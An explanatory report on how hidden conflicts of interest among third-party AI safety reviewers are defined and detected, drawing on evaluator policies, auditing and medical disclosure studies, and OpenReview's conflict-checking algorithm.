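# How hidden conflicts of interest are detected among reviewers of AI safety

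## What counts as a conflict of interest in AI safety assessment

In a third-party assessment, people outside the company that develops an AI model examine the model or the company's safety practices. Governments, customers and the public have few other ways to check a developer's safety claims, because much of the evidence is confidential and takes expertise to read. They therefore depend on the reviewers, the individuals whose judgement enters the assessment. A reviewer who owns shares in the developer, once worked there or has a spouse on its staff may judge it less strictly than someone without such a tie would. Readers can allow for the tie if they know about it. A conflict of interest is hidden when readers don't know about it, whether the reviewer concealed it, forgot it or was never asked about it.

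### The forms of assessment

A small set of organisations does this work. Several are nonprofits, including METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), Transluce and SecureBio. Others include the British government's AI Security Institute and the consulting firm Accenture, which joined the field in September 2026. Assessments range from a few days of testing to months inside a developer's offices.

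Reviewers evaluate a model by giving it questions and tasks and analysing its responses, to learn what it can do or whether it misbehaves. SecureBio, which tests what models can do in biology, evaluated OpenAI's Astra model before its public release. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that SecureBio had agreed to five business days, received four, and cut the scope of its tests. An independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more, according to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators. Even a longer evaluation would not certify that a model is safe. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the science as too young to give confident assurance of that.

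Developers also write their own risk reports, and an outside organisation can review the reasoning. Anthropic argued in a February 2026 report that catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR (2026) reviewed that section of the report, with access to some non-public material, and found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

Many developers have published safety frameworks, which set out how they will manage the gravest risks. A compliance review has the narrower purpose of checking whether a developer follows its framework. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, distinguish this from an adequacy review, which examines whether the framework itself is good enough. A developer can comply fully with a weak framework. By the time of the paper, Anthropic and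 the technology company G42 had committed to commissioning compliance reviews.

Full audits remain largely a proposal. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define one as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. They grade audits on four levels of assurance, place the best current practice at the lowest level, and consider the top two not yet feasible. An auditor at the second level might, for example, check a developer's account of its safeguards by reading governance records and interviewing staff. Today's reviewers mostly have to take that account on trust.

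Embedded evaluators work inside the developer with access close to an employee's. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. The argument for this arrangement is that testing a finished model comes too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points to dangers that arise long before release, while a developer is still training a model or using it internally.

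A conflict of interest can matter more in some forms of assessment than in others. A program can score a multiple-choice test of biology knowledge, so a biased reviewer has little influence on the score once the questions are fixed. Whether a risk report "adequately supports" its conclusion is entirely a matter of opinion. In embedded evaluation, reviewers also have daily contact with the people under review.

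### The risk of bias and bias itself

A conflict of interest is a tie or interest that creates a risk of biased judgement, whether or not bias occurs. MIT's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Research Policy* (2025) counts as a conflict any case where money or another personal interest has the "potential to compromise" how objectively a researcher designs, carries out or reports a study. This definition applies to AI assessment with little change.

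A reviewer who holds shares in a developer has a conflict of interest even if she shows no bias and writes a harsh, accurate assessment. A reviewer with no ties may write a lenient assessment because he misread the data or likes the developer's staff. Defining conflicts by the risk of bias is practical for two reasons. Outsiders can often establish whether someone owned shares, but they can rarely tell from a single assessment whether bias shaped it. And if the definition required proof of bias, declaring a conflict would mean admitting bias, which would give reviewers a strong reason to declare nothing.

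Policies commonly distinguish actual, potential and perceived conflicts, though usage varies. A reviewer who holds OpenAI shares while evaluating an OpenAI model has an actual conflict, even if the shares haven't affected her judgement. If she holds the shares while evaluating a Google model but may move to the OpenAI project next month, her conflict is potential. If she sold the shares last year, she no longer has a financial interest, but she has a perceived conflict if a reasonable outsider might still wonder about her loyalties.

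Perceived conflicts are the most contentious of these, because it is not obvious why an appearance should count. The usual answer is that an assessment exists to give other people grounds for trust. Bak-Coleman (2026) quotes a test of this kind used by METR in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*. Staff write down the full details of any possible conflict and ask whether, if these were published, a reasonable person unaffiliated with METR would have materially less trust in the assessment. Bak-Coleman, a critic of the evaluation organisations, accepts the test but doubts that they pass it, given how freely staff move between developers, charities and evaluators. His argument about legitimacy is strong because it does not depend on showing that anyone's judgement was biased, but it tells readers little about whether any particular assessment is wrong. Another weakness is in the test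 itself, because METR's own staff have to guess what an outsider would think.

A conflict of interest can belong to a single reviewer or to the whole assessment organisation, and the two need different remedies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) includes the condition that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Even if every Accenture reviewer met that condition, a conflict would remain, because Accenture has a separate business relationship with the company to promote the use of Anthropic's AI tools by other companies. NPR found that neither company's press releases acknowledged the issue. Recusal, the removal of a reviewer from an assessment because of a conflict, works when one reviewer holds shares but not when the reviewer's employer has a contract with the company being assessed.

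### Why the problem is acute in AI

Few people can assess AI safety. TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* reported that METR had 20 staff in total in early 2024. METR now lists 25 technical staff and has run pilot risk assessments with five of the largest developers. Accounting firms could supply far more people, but Homewood and colleagues rate the firms' expertise in frontier AI as low. An assessment organisation that recuses a specialist may therefore have no equally skilled replacement.

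People with the skills to assess AI safety also tend to come from the developers. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI, and the Argentine news site El Destape reports in *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* that METR's staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A former employee may be soft on old friends, hard on an old employer, or neither, and the past job alone does not show which. Barnes told TIME that she had been one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees and left partly because she expected to be more effective outside.

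Dependence on developers for access can also create a conflict of interest, because no law obliges them to admit outside evaluators. Brundage and colleagues, who include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, write that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on non-public information. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". When OpenAI announced four embedded assessors in November 2026, it kept the right in many cases to approve individual team members, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (Mother Jones disclosed its own conflict of interest in the article, as its parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) Anthropic also chose what terms to offer METR, though these are looser and allow METR to publish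 without prior approval, subject to limited redactions.

Homewood and colleagues explain how such pressures could lead a reviewer to declare that a developer follows its safety framework when it does not. Auditors want to keep large clients, particularly in a concentrated market with few others to replace them. The pressure may be worse for a small firm, because one large client can supply much of its revenue. A reviewer that also sells the developer consulting or model evaluations has further income at stake. In each case, a lenient finding protects the relationship but creates a false sense of security both inside and outside the developer. Reviewers also have a reason to avoid leniency, because companies generally seek auditors whom others respect, and a reputation for leniency makes a reviewer less attractive to them. Homewood and colleagues suggest that developers choose reviewers who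 provide them with no other paid services, and consider using more than one reviewer.

This account draws on auditing in other industries, and it describes Accenture's position better than METR's. METR takes no payment from AI companies, so it has no fee to lose, but it does receive access to unreleased models and a large supply of free tokens, the units developers use to measure model use. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that these benefits give it an incentive to maintain "a cordial relationship with AI companies". Access may therefore create some of the same pressure that fees create in financial auditing. METR's unfavourable review of Anthropic's risk report is evidence that this incentive does not always prevent criticism, although a single review cannot show how often it does.

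### The five steps of detection

The five steps of detection are declaration, record matching, judgement, response and publication. In a hypothetical case that illustrates them, a researcher spent two years at a developer, left with some shares, and now works for an organisation that is about to assess that developer.

The reviewer first makes a declaration of her interests, usually on a form. She lists her old job but forgets her shares in the developer. The organisation then uses record matching, which compares her name and history with other records, such as the author lists of scientific papers. It finds that she wrote a paper last year with the developer's head of safety. The job and the paper are both signals, observable facts that the organisation treats as evidence of a possible conflict. The shares leave no signal because the developer is a private company and no public register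 lists its small shareholders.

At the judgement step, somebody decides whether the job and the paper together amount to a conflict, and how serious it is. In response, the organisation might recuse the reviewer, confine her to a part of the work where her opinion counts for less, or impose a cooling-off period, a required interval between working for a developer and assessing it. Finally, the organisation publishes which conflicts remained and what it did about them. METR, for instance, commits to mitigating conflicts where possible and disclosing in its reports any that it could not mitigate.

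American medical research follows a similar sequence. Under the *Financial Conflict of Interest Policy* (2024) of Sanford Burnham Prebys, a research institute, investigators disclose significant financial interests. The institute decides whether these create a conflict, manages any conflict it finds, and reports to the public agency that funds the work. The agency's parent department can also ask to see disclosures that the institute judged harmless. This lets an outside body check the institute's judgement, but only about interests that investigators disclosed.

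Errors early in the sequence carry through to the end. In the hypothetical case, even if the organisation judged the job and the paper fairly and published everything it knew, readers would still not learn about the shares.

### Sensitivity and false alarms

Two quantities describe how well a check performs. Sensitivity is the share of real conflicts that it finds. A false alarm is a reviewer whom it flags as conflicted and who is not. Suppose that an organisation checks 40 reviewers, of whom ten have a real conflict:

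| | Real conflict | No conflict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 27 | 31 |
| Total | 10 | 30 | 40 |

The check found six of the ten conflicts, so its sensitivity is 60 per cent. It also raised false alarms for three of the 30 reviewers who had no conflict, or one in ten. These false alarms concern a reviewer's ties, unlike the false finding of compliance that Homewood and colleagues describe, which concerns the developer. The organisation could raise the check's sensitivity by flagging anyone who had ever worked for any developer, but this would produce many more false alarms because the field recruits so heavily from developers, and the organisation could lose a scarce specialist with each one.

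No real organisation would know all the figures in the table. It would flag nine reviewers, look into them and confirm six conflicts. The four it missed would be among the 31 reviewers it cleared, with files that look exactly like the other 27. Six confirmed conflicts could mean a sensitivity of 100 per cent, if there were only six to find, or 30 per cent, if there were 20. False alarms tend to come to light because the reviewer protests or somebody checks the facts, but missed conflicts leave no record. For the same reason, a year with fewer flags may mean that reviewers have fewer ties or that the checks have got worse.

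To estimate a check's sensitivity, an organisation needs a second source of information about its reviewers' ties that the check did not use. That source would show only whether a tie exists. Two sensible people could disagree about whether a five-year-old joint paper counts as a real conflict, and the measured sensitivity will depend on what the organisation decides.

METR gives no detection rate for hidden conflicts in its public summary of its conflict policy, and Bak-Coleman, who mapped ties across a dozen evaluation organisations, cites none from any of them. A figure may exist elsewhere, but the available measurements come mostly from financial auditing, medicine and academic peer review, which have more reviewers and often better public records of their interests.

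## What reviewers are asked to declare, and what they leave out

A declaration is the easiest way for an assessment organisation to learn about a reviewer's ties, and for some ties it is the only way. Anyone can look up her papers and most of her past jobs, but few people besides her know that she kept some shares, that her brother works for the developer or that a recruiter called last week. Her answers depend on her memory, her honesty and what the organisation asks.

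### The published rules

NPR reported that external evaluators of AI have no uniform rules. Each organisation therefore writes its own and decides how much to publish. Five texts concern individual reviewers, and they differ considerably in length and purpose.

METR's About page summarizes its conflict policy in two sentences and links to the full version. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) gives "some details" of an internal policy. AEF-1 is a voluntary standard for evaluators from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. The table below gives AEF-1's rules as Bak-Coleman, a hostile reader, describes them in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026).

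The European Union's AI Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts to advise the European Commission's AI Office. Article 68 contains the basic rules on the experts' interests, and a Commission implementing regulation adds detail. The AI Office considered outside model evaluators separately, at a workshop described in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

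RAND, an American research institute, applies its conflict rules to the papers it publishes. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), for example, includes a disclosure statement. The paper is a research agenda and does not assess any developer, but RAND's reviewers had to make declarations much as a reviewer of AI safety would.

| Text | Interests covered | Relatives covered | Years looked back | Money threshold | Who decides | What is published |
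|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR (summary) | Conflicts of interest, undefined | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given | Conflicts that METR could not mitigate |
| Apollo Research (blog post) | "Financial interest" in the organisation under evaluation | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| AEF-1 (according to Bak-Coleman) | Employment, but not past consulting or pending job offers | Weak on family and friends | Misses recent jobs | Not established | Not established | Not established |
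| EU AI Act, Article 68 | Ties to any provider of AI systems or general-purpose AI models | Not given | Not given | Not given | AI Office | Each expert's declaration |
| RAND (statement in one paper) | For reviewers, relationships or activities that could bias their opinions | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given | Authors' ties in detail, and a general assurance about reviewers |

"Not given" means that the text named in the first column has no rule on this, although a longer underlying policy may have one. "Not established" means that it is unclear whether AEF-1 has a rule.

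Apollo has the simplest published rule. It recuses anyone "considered to have a financial interest" in the organisation under evaluation, so a manager cannot keep a specialist on the project by adding a disclosure to the report. But Apollo does not specify in its post who decides whether a reviewer has a financial interest, or whether the term covers only shares in the reviewer's own name or also her husband's shares, an unpaid consulting invoice or a pension fund. Apollo's internal policy may answer both questions, but a customer who reads an Apollo evaluation has only the post.

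METR's summary does not define a conflict. The test of outside trust that Bak-Coleman quoted from METR in his first article is broader than Apollo's rule, and could cover a friendship or a grudge as easily as a shareholding. But it doesn't list the ties a reviewer should check, so she has to think of a tie herself before she can apply the test to it.

RAND's statement gives much more detail about authors than about reviewers. Three of the authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing and audits to AI developers, and two of them co-founded it and own shares in it. The statement identifies the recommendations that could enlarge Irregular's market and discloses that Irregular staff helped design the interviews the paper is based on, so readers can tell where to be sceptical. The reviewers had to make their own disclosures to RAND, and according to the statement, none of them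 has a financial interest in any organisation that the recommendations could affect. The statement does not name the reviewers, so outsiders cannot check this.

American medical research has more precise rules. The US Public Health Service's regulation, which underlies policies such as Sanford Burnham Prebys's, requires investigators to disclose an interest in a listed company if the past year's payments and the current value of any shares together exceed $5,000. Shares in a private company count whatever their value. The holdings of a spouse and dependent children count too. MIT (2017) similarly adds up pay, sponsored travel and equity from a single source, so a researcher can't treat several small benefits as separate and trivial. Two honest people with the same holdings would give the same answers under these rules, but might not if they were asked only about a "financial interest".

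Published proposals for embedded evaluators are still mostly about organisations. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls on evaluators to disclose and mitigate potential conflicts. Its minimum requirements cover the organisation's ownership, its commercial business with developers and payments that depend on its findings. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) includes conflicts of interest among the matters that the evaluator and the developer should settle in their agreement. This would put the rules in writing before work starts, but it would also let the developer help write the rules for its own evaluators.

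### Asking for facts

An organisation can ask a reviewer for a conclusion ("Do you have a conflict of interest?") or for a fact ("Have you ever worked for any of these companies?"). Asking for a conclusion is shorter but uncovers fewer conflicts.

A reviewer who is asked whether she has a conflict of interest has to remember all her ties, know how the organisation defines a conflict, and decide whether any of her ties meets that definition. A mistake at any of these steps can lead her to wrongly answer "no". If she is instead given a list of companies and asked whether any of them has employed her, she only has to remember, and the list helps her do so. She also doesn't have to decide whether she has a conflict. A reviewer who feels impartial may well conclude that she has none, though she has no special insight into whether she is biased.

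Factual questions also make a false answer harder to defend. A reviewer who denied having a "conflict" and is later found to own shares in Anthropic can say she did not consider them one. That defense fails if she was asked whether she owned shares in the company.

Medical journals have moved towards asking for facts. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors has a standard form for authors that lists grants, consulting fees, royalties, travel, patents, shares and gifts separately and asks for the source of each. Most items cover the previous 36 months. The instructions say that a disclosure does not necessarily indicate bias, and they tell authors to list anything they are unsure about. MIT gives the same advice, "When in doubt-disclose."

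A general question about financial interests can miss serious ties, as an example invented by Bak-Coleman shows. A man co-founds an AI company with his sister, and their father invests. The man later gives his sister his shares and leaves. He then starts an organisation to evaluate AI, funded by his father's charity. While he is evaluating the old company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary. Asked whether he has a financial interest in the company, he could truthfully say that he owns none of it. Questions about past jobs, relatives' shares and current job offers would each have revealed a serious tie.

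Long forms collect private information that mostly turns out to be harmless, and a bored reviewer may tick "no" all the way down the page. A detailed list may also suggest that anything missing from it is exempt. The forms take little time for an organisation with a few dozen staff, and only one or two people need to see the private details. The risk that reviewers treat the list as complete is more serious, and is a good reason to end the form with an open question.

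### A declaration form, item by item

The form should start by listing all the leading developers, regardless of which one the reviewer will assess, partly to protect confidentiality. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only the researchers directly involved in work on an unreleased model know which developer it concerns, and they discuss it by codename. A manager who asked a colleague about ties to that one developer would reveal which developer it was. If reviewers have already declared their ties to every developer, the manager can check the file instead. The list should also include the developers' largest outside shareholders, since someone who owns shares in Amazon or Google indirectly owns a little of Anthropic.

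It is better to ask reviewers "Which of these companies has ever paid you, when, and for what?" than to ask only about employment, because the broader question also covers consulting, paid testing and speaking fees. Medical journals ask only about the past three years, which makes sense for an author with dozens of small sponsors. AI reviewers can reasonably list their whole careers, because OpenAI was founded only in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. Whoever judges the declaration can give less weight to an old job, but can't consider one that the form didn't ask about.

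**Shares and bets.** This item should cover shares, options, stock that the reviewer has earned but cannot yet sell, and stakes held through a private fund. Shares in an unlisted company are hard to value, so the medical rule of disclosing any amount suits developers that are still private. For other investments, a useful model is the staff policy of Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work. As Coefficient Giving describes it, the policy covers individual stocks and bets on prediction markets but excludes index funds and mutual funds. Bets should be included because a reviewer who knows the results of an unpublished evaluation could profit by betting on the model's release date. Holdings in a competitor should be included too, since their owner might gain from a harsh assessment.

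A reviewer should also declare shares she has recently sold and the date of the sale, so that readers can see which assessments came before it. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to hold equity in OpenAI. She wrote in an online forum comment that she had sold all of it to minimise "real or perceived" conflicts with METR's work.

Developers give reviewers benefits other than money, such as travel, model credits, computing time and early access to new products. A researcher may not think of free credits as payment, particularly if she uses them for work. If the disclosure form lists credits by name, she can tell that she has to declare them.

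A form that covers only the past would miss a reviewer who is now negotiating a job with the developer. The form should ask about applications, interviews and informal approaches as well as offers, because a reviewer who hopes for a job has a reason to please the developer before receiving an offer. Answers about future work are also the most likely to change during a long assessment.

**Relatives and friends.** The medical rule covers only spouses and dependent children, which is clear but would miss the sister in Bak-Coleman's example. A better question would be whether the reviewer's partner, parents, siblings, adult children or anyone who shares their home works for a listed company or holds shares in one. Friendship is harder to define in a field where many people know each other. One workable question is whether the reviewer has a close personal relationship with anyone whose work the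 assessment will cover.

Former employees and contractors may have signed contracts that stop them from criticising a developer or revealing what they know. The form should ask reviewers whether they have signed such a contract and let them answer "yes" without describing its terms.

Once the list has jogged the reviewer's memory, the form can ask whether anything else would lower an outsider's trust in the assessment. An open question can bring out pressures that have nothing to do with shares or jobs. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for example, METR acknowledged that its need for strong working relationships with developers had affected some of its judgement calls, such as how hard to contest redactions. It had sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, though it stands by the report's conclusions.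 This pressure would have existed even if every member of the team could have answered "no" to all the financial questions on a form.

A reviewer with nothing to declare under an item should write "none", so that nobody mistakes a blank for an answer. RAND's statement in the paper by Gekker and colleagues has entries for four of the 12 authors, so readers have to infer that the other eight had nothing to declare. The reviewer should also date the form and update it when her circumstances change and at the start of each assessment.

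### How complete declarations are

No known published study has checked AI reviewers' declarations against an independent record. The best measurements come from accounting and medicine.

In January 1999 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) censured PricewaterhouseCoopers, one of the world's largest accounting firms, after some of its staff had owned shares in companies that it audited. The SEC also required a review by an independent consultant. The firm's professionals first reported their own violations of the independence rules, and the consultant then tested a random sample of those reports. The SEC published the findings in *Independent Consultant Finds Widespread Independence Violations at PricewaterhouseCoopers* (2000).

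Of the firm's 2,698 partners, 1,301 reported at least one violation, with an average of five each. The random tests showed that 77.5 per cent of partners had failed to report at least one violation. The consultant estimated from the self-reports and the tests that 86.5 per cent of partners had broken the rules, compared with 10.5 per cent of other professional staff.

Some 48 per cent of partners reported something and about 86.5 per cent had something to report, so self-reporting identified roughly 56 per cent of the partners with a violation. If 77.5 per cent of all partners left something out, only about 9 per cent had violations and reported every one, or roughly one in ten of those with violations. Many partners evidently declared some holdings and omitted others, so even a long and candid-looking declaration may be incomplete.

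The rules at the time were very strict, which makes the figures look worse than they would under narrower rules. A partner could not own shares in any company that the firm audited, even if he had never worked on the audit. Some violations involved bank accounts or insurance policies. The tests measured how well partners reported breaches of a broad rule, and many of those breaches probably had no influence on an audit. But ignorance is unlikely to explain all the gaps, because the partners were experienced professionals whose careers depended on such rules, and they knew that the SEC had ordered the review.

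Medicine offers a different kind of check. Since 2013, American makers of drugs and medical devices have had to send the federal government records of their payments to doctors. The government publishes these records in a database called Open Payments, so researchers can compare what a company says it paid with what a doctor declared.

In *Financial Conflicts of Interest Among Oncologist Authors of Reports of Clinical Drug Trials*, Wayant, Turner and colleagues (2018) examined industry payments to 344 cancer specialists. They found that 76 per cent had received at least one payment, and 32 per cent had not fully disclosed payments from the company that sponsored their trial. Only the second figure measures failure to declare, so quoting 76 per cent as the rate of hidden conflicts would more than double that rate.

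Ziai, Pigazzi and colleagues (2018) studied doctors with much larger interests in *Association of Compensation From the Surgical and Medical Device Industry to Physicians and Self-declared Conflict of Interest*. They took the 100 doctors who had received the most from ten device makers in 2015, with a median payment of about $96,000, and read their published articles. They judged 225 of the articles relevant to the payments, and the doctors had declared the conflict in only 84 of these (37 per cent). The sample is deliberately extreme, so it is weak evidence about ordinary doctors. But it suggests that even payments too large to be easily forgotten can go undeclared.

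*Accuracy of Conflict-of-Interest Disclosures Reported by Physicians* (Okike, Kocher and colleagues, 2009) predates Open Payments but found higher disclosure rates. It compared the 2007 payments to doctors published by five makers of artificial hips and knees with the doctors' disclosures at a large orthopaedic conference in 2008. The doctors had disclosed 245 of 344 payments (71 per cent). They disclosed 79 per cent of payments directly related to their presentations and 50 per cent of those indirectly related.

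Averaging these results would be a mistake because the researchers counted different things. The 71 per cent is a share of payments, the 37 per cent is a share of articles, and the 32 per cent is the share of authors who left something out. A doctor who declares nine of ten payments has a disclosure rate of 90 per cent in a count of payments, but is listed in a count of authors as having failed to disclose fully.

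The closest medical parallel to a reviewer of AI safety is the peer reviewer, who advises a journal on whether to publish a paper. *Payments by Drug and Medical Device Manufacturers to US Peer Reviewers of Major Medical Journals* (Nguyen, Murayama and colleagues, *JAMA*, 2024) covers 1,962 American doctors who reviewed for *The BMJ*, *JAMA*, *The Lancet* or *The New England Journal of Medicine* in 2022. According to Open Payments, 59 per cent of them received at least one payment from industry between 2020 and 2022. The payments totalled $1.06 billion, of which $1 billion was for research, paid to the reviewers or their institutions, and $64 million was general payments for consulting, speaking, meals and similar items. Among reviewers who received general payments, the median was $7,614.

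This study measured how common payments are, not how often reviewers hide them. Journals usually ask reviewers to declare their interests to the editor in confidence. The researchers had no access to those declarations and did not match payments to the papers that each doctor reviewed. A heart surgeon with consulting fees from a device maker may have reviewed only papers on blood pressure, or may have told the editor about the fees. The finding does mean that a journal that excluded every reviewer with an industry payment would lose more than half of the American doctors who review for it.

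The same caution applies to counts of former developer employees at AI assessment organisations. These counts measure how common the tie is, but showing that a conflict was hidden also requires knowing what the reviewers declared and what readers could see.

### Why reviewers leave things out

Okike and colleagues asked doctors who had not disclosed a payment why they hadn't, and 36 replied. The most common answer, from 39 per cent, was that the payment was unrelated to the topic of their presentation. Another 14 per cent said they had misunderstood what they had to disclose, and 11 per cent said they had declared the payment but the conference organisers had mistakenly left it out of the programme. The sample is small, and the answers probably understate concealment because people rarely volunteer that they hid something. They still show that when a published report omits a conflict, the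 reviewer may have declared it.

A reviewer's private judgement that a tie is irrelevant is the hardest of these causes to deal with, because it can be sincere. A biologist who once advised a developer on hiring may see no link between that work and her evaluation of the developer's latest model. She may be right, but if she leaves the tie out, she makes a decision that her organisation was supposed to make. Judgements of irrelevance cannot explain every omission, though, because doctors in the same study failed to disclose about a fifth of the payments that were directly related to their talks.

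Reviewers are most likely to forget small, old or passive interests. The PricewaterhouseCoopers partners reported violations that included mutual funds and insurance products, which few people review before they fill in a form. An AI researcher might forget model credits from two years ago or a small stake in a friend's investment fund. It helps to give reviewers a list of named companies and to ask them to look at recent tax and brokerage statements before answering.

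Confidentiality agreements can prevent a reviewer from declaring a tie that she would otherwise disclose. Barnes wrote in the same forum comment that she had signed a secret release with a non-disparagement clause when she left OpenAI, though she did not think a strict reading of it was enforceable. Kelsey Piper reported in the Vox article *ChatGPT Can Talk, but OpenAI Employees Sure Can't* (2024) that the company's exit agreements barred former staff from criticising it or acknowledging that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the restrictions after the article appeared. Until then, a former employee who truthfully answered a question about such agreements could have breached one.

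Assessment work can create similar obligations. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes a mutual nondisclosure agreement under which Anthropic checked the text before publication. Because the arrangement was a pilot, Anthropic could also have vetoed the review. It made no redactions and allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way. If Anthropic had refused that permission, a team member who later assessed a rival developer might have been unable to name this work on a public form. An organisation can reduce the problem by asking developers in advance for permission to disclose that an agreement exists.

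Deliberate concealment is hard to tell apart from the other causes. In 2018 José Baselga resigned as chief medical officer of Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, days after ProPublica and *The New York Times* reported that he had failed to disclose payments from drug companies in dozens of research articles. He said the omissions were unintentional. The companies had reported many of the payments to Open Payments, a public database, but those records could not show whether he had left the payments out of his articles on purpose.

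The rules can encourage concealment. If every declared financial interest leads to recusal, as under Apollo's published norm, a reviewer who wants to stay on a project has a reason to hide an interest unless someone is likely to find out. A rule that allowed small interests with disclosure would weaken that reason, but would leave more conflicted reviewers at work. It is probably better to keep the strict rule and raise the chance of discovery. Doctors face some chance of discovery because of Open Payments, yet many still leave payments out.

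### Checking declarations in AI

There is no known public register of AI developers' payments to reviewers. Open Payments, the medical database, depends on a law that requires companies to report, and AI has no equivalent law. Brundage and colleagues propose mandatory disclosure of financial relationships for auditors of frontier AI. If only auditors had to disclose, this would still fall short of Open Payments, whose strength is that companies supply the information.

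The omission rates from accounting and medicine cannot serve as estimates for AI. An accounting partner had to keep track of thousands of client companies, and a doctor may have dozens of sponsors. An AI reviewer has perhaps ten developers to think about, which should make forgetting less common. But shares in a private developer are much harder to discover than a payment in a public database, so a reviewer who wanted to conceal them would be less likely to be caught. The evidence still has some relevance to AI, because it shows that experienced professionals left out interests they had clear instructions to report, some of them large. In each case, only a second source of information revealed the omission.

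An assessment organisation could create its own second source by copying the method used at PricewaterhouseCoopers. It would ask randomly chosen reviewers for their brokerage and tax records and compare these with their declarations. Reviewers would have to consent when they joined, and an outside accountant could do the checking to protect their privacy. The method would work for shares and income, but not for friendships or informal job talks.

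Small numbers limit what such a test can establish. Suppose that nine of an organisation's 40 reviewers have left something out of their declarations. A random test of ten reviewers would find no omissions about one time in 20, and the organisation might wrongly conclude that the declarations were complete. An organisation this small could check everyone instead, which would be impractical for an accounting firm with thousands of partners.

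## Checking declarations against other records

Much of a researcher's career is on public record. Papers list their authors and where they work, patents list their inventors, and many funders publish the names of the people they support. An assessment organisation can compare these records with what it knows about the developer and look for ties missing from the reviewer's declaration. This works well for finding joint papers and past jobs. It rarely reveals shares in a private company, and it reveals friendships only when the friends have also worked together.

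### From a name to a possible conflict

The organisation first has to establish which records belong to the reviewer, because other people may share her name and she may have published under more than one. The easiest way is to ask her for every name she has used, her profile pages and her ORCID number, a free identifier that researchers can attach to their papers. The organisation then collects her records, each of which reveals some ties and misses others.

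| Record | Ties it can reveal | Ties it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Job histories | Past work for the developer | Jobs that the reviewer left off, and work through an agency |
| Email domains | An affiliation that she did not list as a job | Anything done from a personal address |
| Papers | Recent work with the developer's staff | Unpublished projects, and staff whom the developer does not credit |
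| Grants | Research money from the developer | Private gifts and free model credits |
| Patents | Inventions made with or for the developer | Recent applications, which usually stay secret for 18 months |
| Company registers | Directorships and jointly founded companies | Shareholders of most private American companies |

The organisation needs the same facts about the developer, including its email domains, its subsidiaries and the staff named on its papers and patents. A program can then look for anything that appears in both the reviewer's records and the developer's. Ties older than a set limit are excluded, such as jobs that ended more than five years ago.

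A person then checks that each remaining record concerns the right reviewer and compares it with her declaration. Most records should match something she has already declared. If one doesn't, it makes sense to ask her about it, because she may have forgotten the tie or the record may be wrong.

Record matching has found ties between editors and authors on a large scale in academic publishing. Liu, AlShebli and Rahwan (2023, *Current policies governing editorial conflicts of interest are ineffective*) examined half a million papers from six publishers that name the editor who handled each paper. Some policies recommend that editors step aside if they share an institution with an author or have recently worked with one, and others require it. The researchers still found many papers whose editors had such ties, and journals tended to accept those papers faster, which could reflect favouritism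 or the editor's familiarity with the subject.

### The OpenReview algorithm

OpenReview is a website on which many AI conferences run their peer review. Authors and reviewers keep profiles there with their email addresses, jobs, papers and personal relations. A conference can use OpenReview's software to compare the profiles of a paper's authors with the profile of each possible reviewer. The *Source code for openreview.tools* is public, and its default check works like this:

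1. List the internet domains of each person's email addresses and employers, such as stanford.edu. Add the broader domains that contain them, so that a department's address matches its university's. Delete 13 common webmail domains, such as gmail.com, which would otherwise link strangers.
2. List the people whom she has named as relations, such as relatives, advisers and co-workers.
3. List the identifiers of her papers on OpenReview.
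4. Drop the jobs, relations and papers that fall outside the time window.
5. Pool the authors' lists and report everything that they share with the reviewer's.

Let A be the set of authors and r the reviewer, and let D, P and R stand for domains, papers and relations. The software reports

(D_A ∩ D_r) ∪ (P_A ∩ P_r) ∪ (A ∩ R_r) ∪ ({r} ∩ R_A)

where ∩ picks out what two sets have in common and ∪ combines the results. It also flags a reviewer who is herself an author. If the result is empty, the software has found no conflict. Otherwise, as OpenReview's guide *How to Compute Conflicts Between Users* explains, the organisers get a list of the shared items, so they can see why the software flagged someone.

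The last two terms of the formula make the check work in both directions. If a reviewer leaves her former adviser off her profile, the software still finds the tie if he listed her. An assessment organisation could copy this by asking reviewers about their ties to the developer's staff on a project, and asking the staff about their ties to the reviewers. It would then miss a forgotten tie only if both people forgot it.

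The check for joint papers compares the papers' identifiers, which avoids confusing people who share a name. But it can find a joint paper only if the paper is attached to both people's OpenReview profiles. A report that two researchers published on a company blog usually wouldn't appear there.

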